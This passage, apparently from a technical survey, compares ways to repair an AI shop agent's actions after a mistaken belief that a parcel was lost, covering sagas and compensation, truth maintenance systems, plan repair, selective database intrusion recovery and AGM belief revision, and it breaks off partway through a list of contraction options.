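Service providers could at least publish the compensations they do offer. Perera and colleagues propose adding a field to the Model Context Protocol, a standard format in which providers describe their tools to agents. In this field, the provider names the tool that reverses a given tool's action, once for all agents that use the service. Because the field contains only a name, an agent could learn from the supplier's entry that orders can be cancelled, but not that cancelling costs 10 euros or that the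 deadline is Wednesday.

In 2025 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed more broadly that rollbacks should be part of a shared infrastructure for AI agents. Common arrangements could save each developer from negotiating with each counterparty, but they would need rules about who can demand a reversal and who pays for it. Suppliers that had to accept every cancellation would pay for other people's mistakes, and buyers who regretted a purchase could blame it on an agent's false belief. Fees and deadlines like those for A3 are one way to share the cost.

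### When no step has failed

The main objection to using sagas here is that a saga starts compensating when a step fails, and on Monday every step succeeded. The database accepted the new status, the payment service sent the refund and the supplier took the order. In the usual life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the program discards its stored compensations once the whole task has succeeded, so none would be left to run by Tuesday.

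Someone could keep the compensations and start them by hand, but a saga undoes steps in reverse order. It would first put back the other customer's old address, which is wrong, and then return 40 orders to a carrier that has suspended the route. If each booking cost 5 euros to change, this would cost 200 euros, 20 times the fee for cancelling the replacement, and the shop would have to move the orders again afterwards. The saga would also leave in place a saved note that this carrier loses parcels, unless the agent had saved it as one of the steps.

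Defenders of compensation can reply that none of this is essential to the idea. Some of the formal languages in Colombo and Pace's survey keep compensations after a task has finished, and some let the programmer decide when to run them. One allows several groups to be active at once. A program making provisional bookings, for example, can store a confirmation for each booking in one group and a cancellation in another, then run whichever group it needs.

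The shop could use the same device to keep a group of compensations for each premise. The compensations for A1 to A5 would go in the group for P, and the one for A6 would go elsewhere. The failure of P would then trigger the compensations in its group. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's framework could also accommodate this. They list dependencies that concern transactions beginning, committing and aborting, but they let others define new events, and "premise P has failed" could be one.

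There is some evidence that following dependencies keeps a repair small. Chang and Geng simulated a machine breakdown in six factory schedules. A repair that followed the dependencies from the broken machine changed 7.2 operations on average, while recomputing the schedule from that point changed 59.8. (Recomputing did finish the jobs sooner.)

A factory schedule, though, specifies from the start which operation depends on which. In the shop, a log of tool calls would show that the agent ordered a replacement for 150 euros, but not that it did so because it believed P. The agent, or a program watching it, would have to record that reason on Monday. Even then, the group for P would include A5, and running the whole group would move the 40 orders back. To keep the orders where they are, the program would also need a record that the carrier's notice was a second reason for the move.

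## Keeping the reasons for each belief: truth maintenance systems

A *truth maintenance system* is a program that stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws a belief when all its reasons have failed. AI researchers developed these systems in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that had to reason from guesses. The shop could have used one on Monday to record that P was only one of the agent's two reasons for moving the 40 orders.

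The best argument for storing reasons is that a list of beliefs and actions doesn't contain enough information to repair them. Suppose two shops' agents hold the same beliefs, including a saved note that this carrier loses parcels, and took the same actions at the same times. One agent inferred the note from parcel 17, and the other from a table of last year's losses, which it read but didn't save. When P fails, the first agent should drop the note and the second should keep it. A program given only the lists has to treat both shops the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

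Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, claims that stored reasons pinpoint which assumptions support a belief. The idea appealed to engineers because they expected to be wrong often. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, treats design as the repair of plans that are almost right. An engineer who works this way needs to know which assumptions each result depends on to find the one that caused a fault. Some theorists, however, deny that beliefs need stored reasons at all.

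### Going back to the guess that caused the failure

The technique began with a program for analysing electrical circuits, which Stallman and Sussman described in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (1976). The program applies rules to work out facts about a circuit, such as a voltage. With each new fact it stores a *justification*, which names the rule and the earlier facts the rule used. Sometimes the program has to guess, for instance about the state of a transistor. If a guess leads to a contradiction, the program follows the justifications back to the guesses responsible and changes one of them, a method called *dependency-directed backtracking*.

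The usual alternative is chronological backtracking, which changes the most recent guess even if that guess had nothing to do with the failure. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) compares the two on a small puzzle. A program must choose 0 or 1 for each of x, y and z. It then calculates a from x, b from y and c from z, and each calculation is slow. A solution is valid only if a differs from b and b differs from c.

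The program starts with all three at 0 and finds that a equals b. Chronological backtracking changes z to 1 and calculates c again, which can't help, because a and b don't depend on z. Dependency-directed backtracking goes back to y instead. It stores the pair "x = 0 and y = 0" as a *nogood*, a combination of assumptions that the program never needs to try again. It also keeps the value of c already calculated, since c doesn't depend on y.

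| Method | Slow calculations needed to find both solutions |
|---|---|
| Try all eight combinations from scratch | 24 |
| Chronological backtracking | 14 |
| Follow the justifications and reuse earlier results | 6 |

De Kleer calls the puzzle pathological, so the savings on real problems could be quite different. But a saga wastes effort in the same way if it starts its repair with A6 just because A6 came last.

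### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle turned the technique into a general-purpose program, which he described most fully in 1979. He separated the problem solver, which draws conclusions, from the truth maintenance system, which keeps track of them. The problem solver reports each conclusion and its justification to the truth maintenance system. That system stores each belief as a *node* and labels it *in* if the stored justifications currently support it, or *out* if they don't. The label records only whether a belief is supported, so a belief labeled *out* may still be true.

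Each justification has two lists of nodes, an *in-list* and an *out-list*. It is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. A node needs only one valid justification to be in. The out-list lets a program believe something by default, unless a particular objection turns up. For example, the justification for the agent's belief on Monday that parcel 17 was lost could have "the agent read 'lost' on the carrier's page" on its in-list and "the agent misread the page" on its out-list.

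Here are the shop's beliefs, where B1 to B6 are the beliefs that prompted actions A1 to A6:

| Belief | In-list | Out-list | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: the agent read "lost" on the carrier's page | Empty | Empty | In | In |
| M: the agent misread the page | No justification until Tuesday | | Out | In |
| P: parcel 17 is lost | W | M | In | Out |
| L: this carrier loses parcels | P | Empty | In | Out |
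| S: the carrier has suspended the route | Empty | Empty | In | In |
| B1: order 17 should be marked as lost | P | Empty | In | Out |
| B2: the shop owes the customer 240 euros | P | Empty | In | Out |
| B3: the customer needs a replacement | P | Empty | In | Out |
| B4: the customer should hear about the loss | P | Empty | In | Out |
| B5: the 40 orders should go to another carrier | L in one justification, S in another | Empty | In | In |
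| B6: the other customer's address needs correcting | Empty | Empty | In | In |

A justification with two empty lists is always valid. The shop uses this kind for things it takes as given, such as the carrier's notice and the other customer's request.

On Tuesday someone checks the carrier's page, and the shop adds a justification for M. The system then updates the labels in four steps:

1. It collects every node whose present label depends on M, then every node whose label depends on those, and so on to the end of each chain.
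2. It erases the labels of the nodes it has collected.
3. It checks their justifications against the nodes that still have labels. If a node has a valid justification, the system labels it in. If all its justifications have failed, the system labels it out. Otherwise the node waits until the system has settled more labels.
4. If some nodes are still waiting because they depend on each other, the system counts the undecided ones as out and finishes the labelling.

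P depended on M being out, so the system collects P, along with L and B1 to B4. When a node has several valid justifications, Doyle's system marks one as its current support, and step 1 follows only that one. The system therefore collects B5 and erases its label only if the agent first decided to move the orders because of L. In step 3, M is in, so P's only justification fails, and P, L and B1 to B4 go out. If B5 was collected, its justification from L fails too, but the one from S is still valid, so B5 comes back in with S as its support. The system never collects B6, so B6 keeps its label.

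### Why reasons must not go round in a circle

Suppose the agent had also stored L as a second reason for P, reasoning that this carrier loses parcels and so parcel 17 is probably lost. But L rests on P. If the system labelled both nodes "in", each would give the other a valid justification, and P would stay "in" even after the discovery that the agent had misread the page. The refund and the email would still seem justified.

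Doyle's system prevents this by requiring *well-founded support*, which means that a node's reasons must trace back to a starting point without passing through the node itself. In the update above, neither P nor L can get a label in step 3, because each one's label depends on the other's. Step 4 then labels both *out*. An agent with a long-term memory could easily create such a circle by saving a conclusion and later reading it as if it were fresh evidence.

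Circles that pass through out-lists cause more trouble. If a node's only justification has that node on its out-list, the node should be in when it is out and out when it is in, so no labelling is correct. De Kleer notes that such circles can make the procedure run forever, and that checking for them takes a lot of computation.

### When two beliefs contradict each other

Instead of finding out directly that the agent misread the page, the shop might get a depot scan showing that parcel 17 was safely in the carrier's depot on Monday. The shop would accept this belief, C, unless the scanner was wrong. P and C can't both be true.

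Doyle's system looks for the assumptions behind the contradiction, meaning the beliefs that hold only because something else is out. Here they are P and C. It picks one as the *culprit* and makes it go out by adding a justification for a node on its out-list. If it picks P, it adds a justification for M, with W and C on the in-list. That is, the agent must have misread the page, given what it read and where the parcel was. If it picks C, it adds a justification for the belief that the scanner was wrong, and the refund stands.

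So the stored reasons narrow the problem to two beliefs but don't determine which is false. Someone has to decide that, perhaps by ranking the carrier's scans above the agent's reading of a web page.

### De Kleer's system: labels made of assumptions

Johan de Kleer, at Xerox, had been working on programs that find faults in circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts what the circuit should do. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components that prediction depends on must be faulty. To choose the most useful next measurement, the program has to compare predictions that contradict each other, but Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

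De Kleer therefore replaced the labels "in" and "out" with a list of sets of assumptions. Each set is enough, with the stored justifications, to derive the belief. The system keeps every label

- *sound*: the belief follows from each set in the list;
- *complete*: any other consistent set from which the belief follows contains one of the listed sets;
- *minimal*: no listed set contains another;
- *consistent*: no listed set contains a nogood.

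When the problem solver adds a justification, the system takes one set from the label of each belief the justification relies on and merges them. It does this for every possible combination, then discards the sets that break a condition. In de Kleer's example, the letters stand for assumptions, and {A, B, E} is a known nogood. The belief "x + y = 1" has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and "x = 1" has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. The problem solver infers that y = 0 from these two beliefs.

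| Set for "x + y = 1" | Set for "x = 1" | Merged set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Keep |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Discard, because it contains the nogood |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Discard, because it contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Keep |

The label of "y = 0" is therefore {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}. If this label has changed, the system updates the beliefs that depend on "y = 0" in the same way. Circular reasons need no special treatment, because two beliefs that support only each other both have empty labels, and neither can add anything to the other's.

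In the shop example, *reading* can stand for the assumption that the agent read the page correctly, *notice* for the assumption that the carrier's notice is right, and *request* for the assumption that the other customer's request is genuine. P, L and B1 to B4 have the label {reading}. B5's label has two sets, {reading} and {notice}, and B6's label is {request}. On Tuesday the shop declares {reading} a nogood, and the system deletes it from every label. P, L and B1 to B4 then have empty labels, B5 has only {notice}, and B6 still has {request}.

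### Speed and rival hypotheses

De Kleer's system does most of its computation when a justification arrives, which leaves little to do for later queries. To find out whether a belief holds under a set of assumptions, the program checks whether that set contains one of the sets in the belief's label. De Kleer stores each set as a string of bits, one per assumption, which makes the check very fast. Doyle's system has to relabel its nodes whenever the assumptions change. According to de Kleer, who was arguing for his own design, resolving one contradiction in Doyle's system often creates others, and a belief may switch between in and out many times before the labels settle.

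The ability to hold rival hypotheses could be useful to the shop on Tuesday morning, when it has the depot scan but doesn't yet know whether to trust it. The scan and the agent's reading form a nogood, which only means that the two can't be combined. The system still keeps what follows from each:

- If the reading is right, the parcel is lost and all six actions are justified.
- If the scan is right, only moving the 40 orders and correcting the address are justified.

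The shop can see that those two actions are fine either way. The other four depend on who is right about parcel 17, and the shop should find out before Wednesday, while it can still cancel the replacement. Doyle's system would have chosen one belief to reject and shown the shop only one of these possibilities.

But labels can grow exponentially, because n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets. De Kleer reports that the system is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most sets either never come up or contain a small nogood that rules them out at once. He argues that it takes some ingenuity to construct a case that forces the system to consider every set.

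Ordinary situations can produce large labels, though. Suppose the shop believes that all 20 orders in a batch are in stock. For each order, it has one confirmation from the warehouse and another from the supplier, and either is enough. To support the belief about the whole batch, a set must include one confirmation for each order, and there are 2²⁰ ways to choose them. The label would contain 1,048,576 sets, none of which the system could discard. Later researchers built versions that compress labels to avoid this growth.

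Retraction is quick in de Kleer's system only if someone prepared for it. Deleting a justification outright can be very slow, because if the justification had helped to establish a nogood, the system may have to remove the nogood, restore others that it had made redundant and recheck every label. De Kleer's remedy is to add an extra assumption to any justification that might turn out wrong, so that the problem solver can later contradict that assumption. Leaving a doubtful assumption out of the current set without declaring it a nogood is safer still, because the shop can put it back if the agent's reading proves right after all.

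| | Doyle's system | De Kleer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each belief | In or out | Minimal sets of assumptions |
| Work when a premise fails | Relabel everything whose label depended on it | Delete the sets that contain the failed assumption |
| Rival hypotheses | One at a time | Side by side |
| Main cost | Searching for new labels after each change | Labels that can grow exponentially |

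De Kleer concedes that his system is designed to find all solutions and needs extra control to find just one. It suits an investigation in which several explanations are still possible. Doyle's system would probably work well for a shop that only wants to correct its current beliefs.

### The answer is only as good as the stored reasons

Both systems treat a node such as "parcel 17 is lost" only as a symbol linked to other symbols, so they can't check whether a justification is sensible or detect that one is missing. If the agent had never recorded the carrier's notice as a reason for B5, the system would have withdrawn B5 along with P, which is over-invalidation. If the agent had recorded B2 as a given, the refund would still seem justified on Tuesday, which is under-invalidation.

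How much each node covers also matters. B5 treats the move of 40 orders as a single belief. If the carrier's notice covered only 30 of them, the shop would need a separate node for each order to keep those 30 and reconsider the other ten.

Stallman and Sussman's program could store accurate reasons automatically, because a rule's inputs are the reasons for its output. A language model has no such list of inputs for each decision, so getting its reasons requires another method.

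Interest in these systems has nevertheless revived. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, argue that the algorithms of the 1970s and 1980s probably hold useful lessons for building belief change into real agents, because their designers cared about speed and about updating beliefs incrementally. They base this argument on a literature review and leave the engineering to later work.

### Withdrawing a belief doesn't undo an action

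A wrong guess in the circuit program wasted only computing time. The program could fix the mistake by changing the guess and marking everything derived from it as out. The shop's agent has already sent money and email, and marking a belief as out doesn't reverse either.

The shop's reason for *making* the 240-euro refund was B2, which rested on P. Its reason for *believing* "we refunded 240 euros" is the payment service's confirmation, which does not depend on P. When B2 goes out on Tuesday, the belief that the refund took place should stay in, because it is still true.

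A careless designer could easily confuse the two by having the agent store P as the justification for "we refunded 240 euros". The system would then label that statement out on Tuesday. The shop's beliefs would be consistent, but the agent would have no reason to believe that it had paid, and so no reason to ask for the money back. If the parcel really did go missing a week later, the agent might refund the customer a second time.

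What the shop gets from a correct retraction is a mismatch between an action that it took and a reason that it no longer has. It could have the system flag this automatically, with one more belief: "the refund needs repair". The justification for this belief would look like this:

- In-list: "we refunded 240 euros".
- Out-list: B2, and "we have the money back".

On Monday B2 is in, so the justification for "the refund needs repair" isn't valid and that belief is out. When P fails, B2 goes out and the belief comes in. The belief goes out again once the shop has collected the money, although it is still true that the shop made the refund. With a similar belief for each of the six actions, the system would flag A1 to A4 on Tuesday, but not A5 or A6.

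That list would be very useful, but it covers only the shop's duties, not the supplier's cancellation deadline or the wording of the second email. The shop could add beliefs about those things, but someone would still have to carry out the repairs. De Kleer's system can reason from "the parcel is lost" and "the parcel is safe" at the same time, but the shop still has to choose whether to send a refund.

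### Carrying reasons into plans

Planning researchers worked on a closely related problem, since the decisions in a plan also depend on each other. *A Representation for Robot Plans* (Hayes, 1975), which predates the circuit program, describes a system that plans journeys on a large public transport network. The system stores each plan in a form that reflects how the planner arrived at it, and uses this information to modify the plan if something unforeseen makes a step fail. Hayes's program carried out its journeys only in simulation.

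*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) addresses the same problem, with a mobile robot as the motivating example. The SIPE planner uses a plan's stored structure to determine how an unexpected event affects the remaining steps, so it can often keep most of the plan.

Charles Petrie applied truth maintenance to plans more directly in a system called Redux. In *Context Maintenance*, Petrie (1991) argues that ordinary truth maintenance systems don't properly represent a search in which some options are better than others. A planner that gives up its preferred option should remember why, so that it can return to that option if that reason no longer holds. Redux therefore stores reasons for rejecting options as well as for choosing them. Its intended uses included logistics (Petrie, 1992, *Constrained Decision Revision*).

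*Combining Constraint Propagation and Backtracking for Distributed Engineering* (Petrie, Jeon and Cutkosky, 1997) shows how this works in a later version. In this version, a decision has a goal and produces either smaller goals or specific choices, such as a date. The paper's example is a scheduling problem in which four people, Axel, Brigitt, Carl and Dirk, must arrange two meetings in April. If the meetings aren't on consecutive days, Carl and Dirk must hold a third one in between.

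1. The group chooses the 7th and the 19th, which means that it needs the third meeting.
2. Carl and Dirk have no free day in common between those dates. The system traces the conflict to the decision to hold three meetings, among other causes.
3. Axel changes that decision, and the group moves the two meetings to the 25th and 26th. The requirement for a third meeting disappears along with the decision that created it.
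4. Dirk rejects the 25th as too late, and no solution is left.
5. Brigitt offers to cancel another appointment on the 18th. The system links this change to the stored conflict and reports that a solution may now be possible. The 18th and 19th would suit everyone.

Nobody had to start over, and the system let the people decide which choice to give up. But all of these decisions concerned meetings that hadn't happened yet. If Dirk had bought a train ticket for the 7th, the system could have withdrawn the date and its consequences in the schedule, but he would still have had to ask the railway for a refund.

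## Undoing only what depended on bad data: selective database repair

A truth maintenance system traces the consequences of a failed belief, but only among other beliefs. In the late 1990s, database researchers applied the same kind of tracing to changes that programs had already committed. They were concerned with attackers rather than mistaken agents. If an attacker adds a false entry to a company's database and nobody notices for a week, honest staff will base new entries on it. Rolling back the database would also remove their valid work, while deleting only the false entry would leave the entries based on it.

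*Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001; also published as a journal article in 2002) describes a method that repairs the damage and keeps the unaffected work. The method needs only a record of which data each transaction read and wrote, not what the transaction was for.

### Following the damage through a log

The method takes a list of transactions that someone has identified as bad, and a log of every read and write. It then works as follows:

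1. The program reads the log forwards and keeps a set of *dirty* items. When it reaches a bad transaction, it adds everything the transaction wrote to the set.
2. When it reaches any other committed transaction, it checks whether the transaction read a dirty item. If so, it marks the transaction as affected and adds everything it wrote to the set.
3. The program goes back through the log and undoes the bad and affected transactions, latest first, by restoring the old values.

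Suppose the shop's stock database has committed these six transactions, and T1 recorded a delivery of 100 lamps that never arrived:

| Transaction | Read | Wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: record 100 new lamps | Lamp stock: 20 | Lamp stock: 120 | Bad |
| T2: correct an address | Old address | New address | Unaffected |
| T3: cut the lamp price if stock is above 100 | Lamp stock: 120; lamp price: 30 euros | Lamp price: 20 euros | Affected |
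| T4: sell a chair | Chair stock: 8 | Chair stock: 7 | Unaffected |
| T5: bill a customer for a lamp | Lamp price: 20 euros; amount owed: 50 euros | Amount owed: 70 euros | Affected |
| T6: record 5 new lamps | Lamp stock: 120 | Lamp stock: 125 | Affected |

T5 never read the lamp stock, but it used a price that T3 had set based on that stock, so the damage reached it indirectly. The program undoes T6, T5, T3 and T1, which returns the lamp stock to 20, the price to 30 euros and the amount owed to 50 euros. It leaves T2 and T4 in place. A cascading abort follows dependencies in the same way, but here every transaction has already committed.

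### Why an ordinary recovery log is not enough

A log of old and new values, like the one ARIES uses, would show that T3 lowered the price from 30 to 20 euros, but not that T3 had read the lamp stock first. Someone using only this log couldn't tell that T3, unlike T4, depended on the bad data.

Logging every read makes an exact repair possible, but Jajodia and colleagues warn that it can slow the database considerably. A faster option is to work out the reads from the type of transaction. A payment, for example, always reads the rows for one customer, one district and one warehouse, so a program can fill in a template of those reads from the payment's inputs. Templates still identify all the damage, but the repair may also undo some good transactions.

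Luenam and Liu built *ODAM*, a version for Oracle's commercial database. Oracle's log format was confidential, so they attached small programs to the tables to record writes, and inferred reads by matching each incoming statement to a known pattern. People can keep using the database while ODAM repairs it, so a new transaction can read a damaged value before ODAM fixes it. If damage spreads faster than ODAM can undo it, the repair may never finish. The shop would have the same problem if its agent kept acting on P during Tuesday's clean-up, so it should first stop the agent from using P.

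### Saving work that read bad data

The repaired stock figure of 20 is still wrong because it leaves out the five lamps that arrived in T6. T6 read a false total, but it would have added five to any total. In a 2000 article, Liu, Ammann and Jajodia showed how to save transactions like this by rewriting the history.

The program moves good transactions ahead of the bad one, as long as the database would still reach the same final state. In the basic version, a good transaction can move ahead of another if it read nothing that the other wrote. T2 and T4 can therefore move ahead of T1, and T6 can move ahead of T3 and T5. A stronger version also lets a transaction move ahead of another when the two give the same result in either order. This allows T6 to move ahead of T1, since both only add to the stock.

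The new order is T2, T4, T6, T1, T3, T5. To keep the final state the same, the program makes each overtaken transaction use the values it originally read, which Jajodia and colleagues call a *fix*. For instance, T3 still uses a stock of 120, although T6 now comes before it. The program then removes T1, T3 and T5. It can restore the old stock of 20 and run T6's addition again, or compensate for T1 by subtracting 100 from 125. Either way, the result is the correct stock of 25.

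A fix can also prevent a swap that would otherwise be safe. In one of their examples, a transaction doubles x if y is at most 200 and otherwise adds 100. A later transaction halves x if y is at most 200 and otherwise subtracts 10. These two can normally swap places. Suppose, however, that the program has already moved forward a third transaction, which raises y from 150 to 250. Because of its fix, the first transaction still uses the old y and doubles x, while the later one uses the new y and subtracts 10. Starting from x = 100, the original order gives 190 and the swapped order gives 180, so the program can't swap them.

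Jajodia and colleagues prove that the basic version saves exactly the same transactions as the dependency method, and that the stronger version never saves fewer. But using the stronger version requires knowing what each transaction does. A log of reads and writes can't show that T6 merely added to the stock while T3 made a decision based on it.

### Running the affected work again

Rewriting can't save T3 or T5, and undoing them isn't enough, because that leaves the customer who bought the lamp without a bill. A program could instead run the affected transactions again on the corrected data. T3 would find 20 lamps and leave the price at 30 euros, T5 would bill the customer 30 euros, and T6 would bring the stock to 25.

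Retro, a system from 2010, applies selective repair to a whole Linux computer. Kim, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. Retro logs every program's actions, along with each action's inputs and outputs. After an attack, the administrator identifies the action that started it. Retro cancels that action, restores the files it changed and re-runs later actions whose inputs are now different. If a re-run action gives the same result as before, Retro doesn't need to re-run the actions that used that result.

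Stopping early greatly reduces the amount of repair. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file, and a user named Alice later logs in. Her login reads the changed file, so Retro re-runs the step that looked up her entry. Because the entry is the same, Retro leaves the rest of her session alone. In one test, Retro had to repair one process with this check and 430 without it.

Kim and colleagues tested ten attacks, and Retro repaired six without help. In two others, the administrator had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker. The last two required people to redo work by hand, because Retro couldn't re-run the remote computers involved. On a website for submitting conference papers, Retro slowed the server by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. A spare processor core removed almost all of that slowdown. For the most demanding workloads, the slowdown was 89–127%,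 and Retro produced 100–150 GB of logs a day.

Warp (2011) extends the idea to web applications. Retro's administrator has to find the original attack, but with Warp it is enough to supply a corrected version of the faulty program. Warp re-runs the past requests that used the faulty code, and any request that now comes out differently may have been an attack. Chandra, Kim and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, tried this on a wiki with 100 simulated users:

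| Attack | Page visits re-run | Original running time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script, late in the run | 14 of 1,011 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Malicious script, early in the run | 14 of 1,011 | 178 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Forged login | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds |

Warp had to re-run 1,800 database queries when the script attack came early, compared with 258 when it came late, because more of the later activity had touched the same data. The forged login affected every page visit, and the repair took more than nine times as long as the original work. Selective repair is therefore worthwhile only while the damage is limited. Database size matters less. With 5,000 users instead of 100, Warp repaired the late script attack in 48 seconds. In normal use, Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24–27% and stored 2–3.2 GB a day.

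Aire extends repair across separate web services, even when some are temporarily unavailable. In *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services*, Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013) report that it recovered from four realistic attacks. Running an existing question-and-answer site with Aire took 19–30% more processor time and 6–9 KB of storage per request. They found existing applications easy to adapt, but the shop would still have to persuade its payment service and supplier to adapt theirs, just as it needs their cooperation for compensation.

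### Results that people have already seen

Re-running old work can change something that a person has already read. Brown and Patterson (2003) addressed this problem for an email server in *Undo for Operators*. Their system logs each user's requests before they reach the server. After a mistake, the operator rewinds the server's stored data, fixes the problem and replays the requests. If the fix was to a faulty spam filter, for instance, a message that someone read on Monday might no longer be in the inbox after the replay. The system tracks such visible differences and compensates for them. Brown and Patterson report that logging slowed the server only slightly, and that one disk could hold days or weeks of requests.

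Later systems notify users of changes. If a command would have shown different output without the attack, Retro emails the user a comparison of the old and new versions. Warp sometimes can't replay a user's action, for example because the user had edited a page that the attacker created. When the user next logs in, Warp shows them the original and repaired pages and prompts them to choose what to do. But Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that Warp can't undo the disclosure of private data.

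### Repairing the shop's six actions

Suppose the shop's agent keeps its beliefs as rows in a database, and the database logs which rows the agent reads before each action. Then the bad transaction is the one that wrote P.

| Action | What the agent read | If the shop undoes everything affected | If the agent decides again without P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | P | The status returns to "in transit" | It doesn't mark the order as lost |
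| A2 | P | The shop collects 240 euros | It doesn't send a refund |
| A3 | P | The shop cancels the replacement | It doesn't order one |
| A4 | P | The shop can only send a correction | It doesn't send the first email |
| A5 | P and the carrier's notice | The 40 orders go back to the first carrier | It moves the 40 orders, as before |
| A6 | The other customer's request | Nothing happens | It has nothing to reconsider |

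Undoing every affected action would wrongly undo A5, because the carrier's notice was enough to justify it without P. The log shows that the agent read both P and the notice, but unlike stored justifications, it doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. Re-running A5 can reveal this even without stored reasons, because the agent will find the notice again and should reach the same decision.

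Undoing A5 and running it again would be harmless inside a database, but with real carriers the shop would pay to change 40 bookings twice and end up with the same bookings. The shop should re-run only the decision, without letting the agent make any bookings, and compare the result with what the agent did on Monday. If they match, the shop can leave the bookings alone, just as Retro leaves most of Alice's session alone.

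### A language model has no read log

Tracing works well for events outside the model. The harness can log each tool call, and the shop's database can log who reads which row. If a colleague opens order 17, sees "lost" and files a claim, the shop can use the log to find that claim.

It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's context affected its actions. An ordinary program requests particular rows, so a database can log them. A language model receives its whole context at once, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and any of it may have affected the next action. The harness could log the entire context as the model's reads, but then every action after P entered the context would count as affected, and the repair would be hardly more selective than a rollback. If the agent corrected the other customer's address later in the same session, for example, the shop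 would have to undo A6 too. Starting a new session for each customer would help, because most of the agent's contexts would then not contain P.

Software can sometimes infer links that were not recorded. *Rectify* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2017) used machine learning to match the requests a web application received with the database statements they caused, without changing the application. It removed the effects of malicious requests from three widely used applications and kept the valid data. A web application tends to handle similar requests in similar ways, which gives the program a pattern to learn. But an agent might refund one customer because of a lost parcel and the next because of a complaint, with identical calls to the payment service, so the calls alone would not show the reason for each refund.

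Re-running the agent's decisions avoids the need for a read log, but a model can give different answers to the same input, so a new decision might differ from Monday's for reasons unrelated to P. Ordinary programs can cause similar trouble. When Retro removed an attacker's account and re-ran the command that had created Alice's, the command would have given her a different user number, so Kim and colleagues changed it to try the original number first. Warp records the results of unpredictable functions, such as random choices, and reuses them during repair. The shop can't reuse the model's old answer, because the purpose of re-running the decision is to get a new one.

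## Revising beliefs with least change and replanning: formal belief revision

With stored reasons or read logs, an agent repairs the shop by going back over what happened on Monday. An agent could instead ignore that history, change its beliefs only as much as the news about P requires, check the state of the shop on Tuesday, and make a new plan.

Suppose the agent knows that parcel 17 is safe, that the customer has 240 euros of the shop's money, that it can still cancel the replacement for 10 euros, and that the first carrier has suspended the route. If its goal is for every customer to get what they paid for, once, and to be correctly informed, a planner can work out the repairs to A1–A4 without anyone establishing why the agent acted as it did on Monday. The planner will leave the 40 orders alone because the old route is closed, and will keep the other customer's address because it is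 correct.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman (1986) and Peter Gärdenfors (1990) gave general arguments against keeping track of the reasons for beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes both arguments and then answers them. Harman relied on experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something, and often went on believing it after learning that the evidence was worthless. Gärdenfors argued that tracking the sources of beliefs takes a great deal of effort and is seldom worthwhile, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Tracking can also take a lot of storage in software, as Retro's large logs show.

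### Expansion, contraction and revision

Changing beliefs "only as far as required" needs a definition. The standard theory, AGM, is named for the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. It combines Gärdenfors's work on conditional sentences with Alchourrón and Makinson's work on changes in legal codes.

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of statements, K, that contains everything that follows logically from it. If K contains P and "if P, then the shop owes a refund", it also contains "the shop owes a refund". No real agent works out all the consequences of its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read K as what the agent is committed to believing. K can change in three ways:

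- *Expansion*, K + q, adds the statement q and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ q, removes q and adds nothing.
- *Revision*, K ∗ q, adds q and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

Gärdenfors (1990), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, gives a faulty measuring instrument as a case for contraction, because its owner has lost the reasons for some beliefs without learning that they are false. The shop is in the same position if it learns only that the agent misread the carrier's page. It should stop believing that parcel 17 is lost, but it has no grounds yet for believing that the parcel is safe. It would be too early to ask the customer for 240 euros, so the shop should look for the parcel first. If a depot scan then shows the parcel on a shelf, the shop should revise its beliefs by adding "not P", written ¬P.

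Contraction has six basic postulates, where Cn(K) means everything that follows from K:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ q = Cn(K ÷ q) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | q ∉ K ÷ q, unless q is a logical truth | The agent no longer believes q |
| Inclusion | K ÷ q ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If q ∉ K, then K ÷ q = K | Giving up something it never believed changes nothing |
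| Extensionality | If q and r are logically equivalent, then K ÷ q = K ÷ r | The wording of q doesn't matter |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ q) + q | Adding q back restores every old belief |

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K ∗ q = (K ÷ ¬q) + q.

To accept q, the agent first gives up the belief that q is false and then adds q. In the shop example, it gives up P and then adds ¬P. The postulates for revision require, among other things, that the agent believe q afterwards and that its beliefs be consistent whenever q is consistent.

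### One contraction with three permitted answers

The postulates limit how an agent may give up P, but they don't determine what else it gives up. Consider just two of the agent's beliefs, P ("parcel 17 is lost") and L ("this carrier loses parcels"). Each could be true or false, which makes four possible situations, and on Monday the agent accepts only the one in which both are true. To give up P, it has to admit at least one situation in which P is false. There are two of these, so it has three options:

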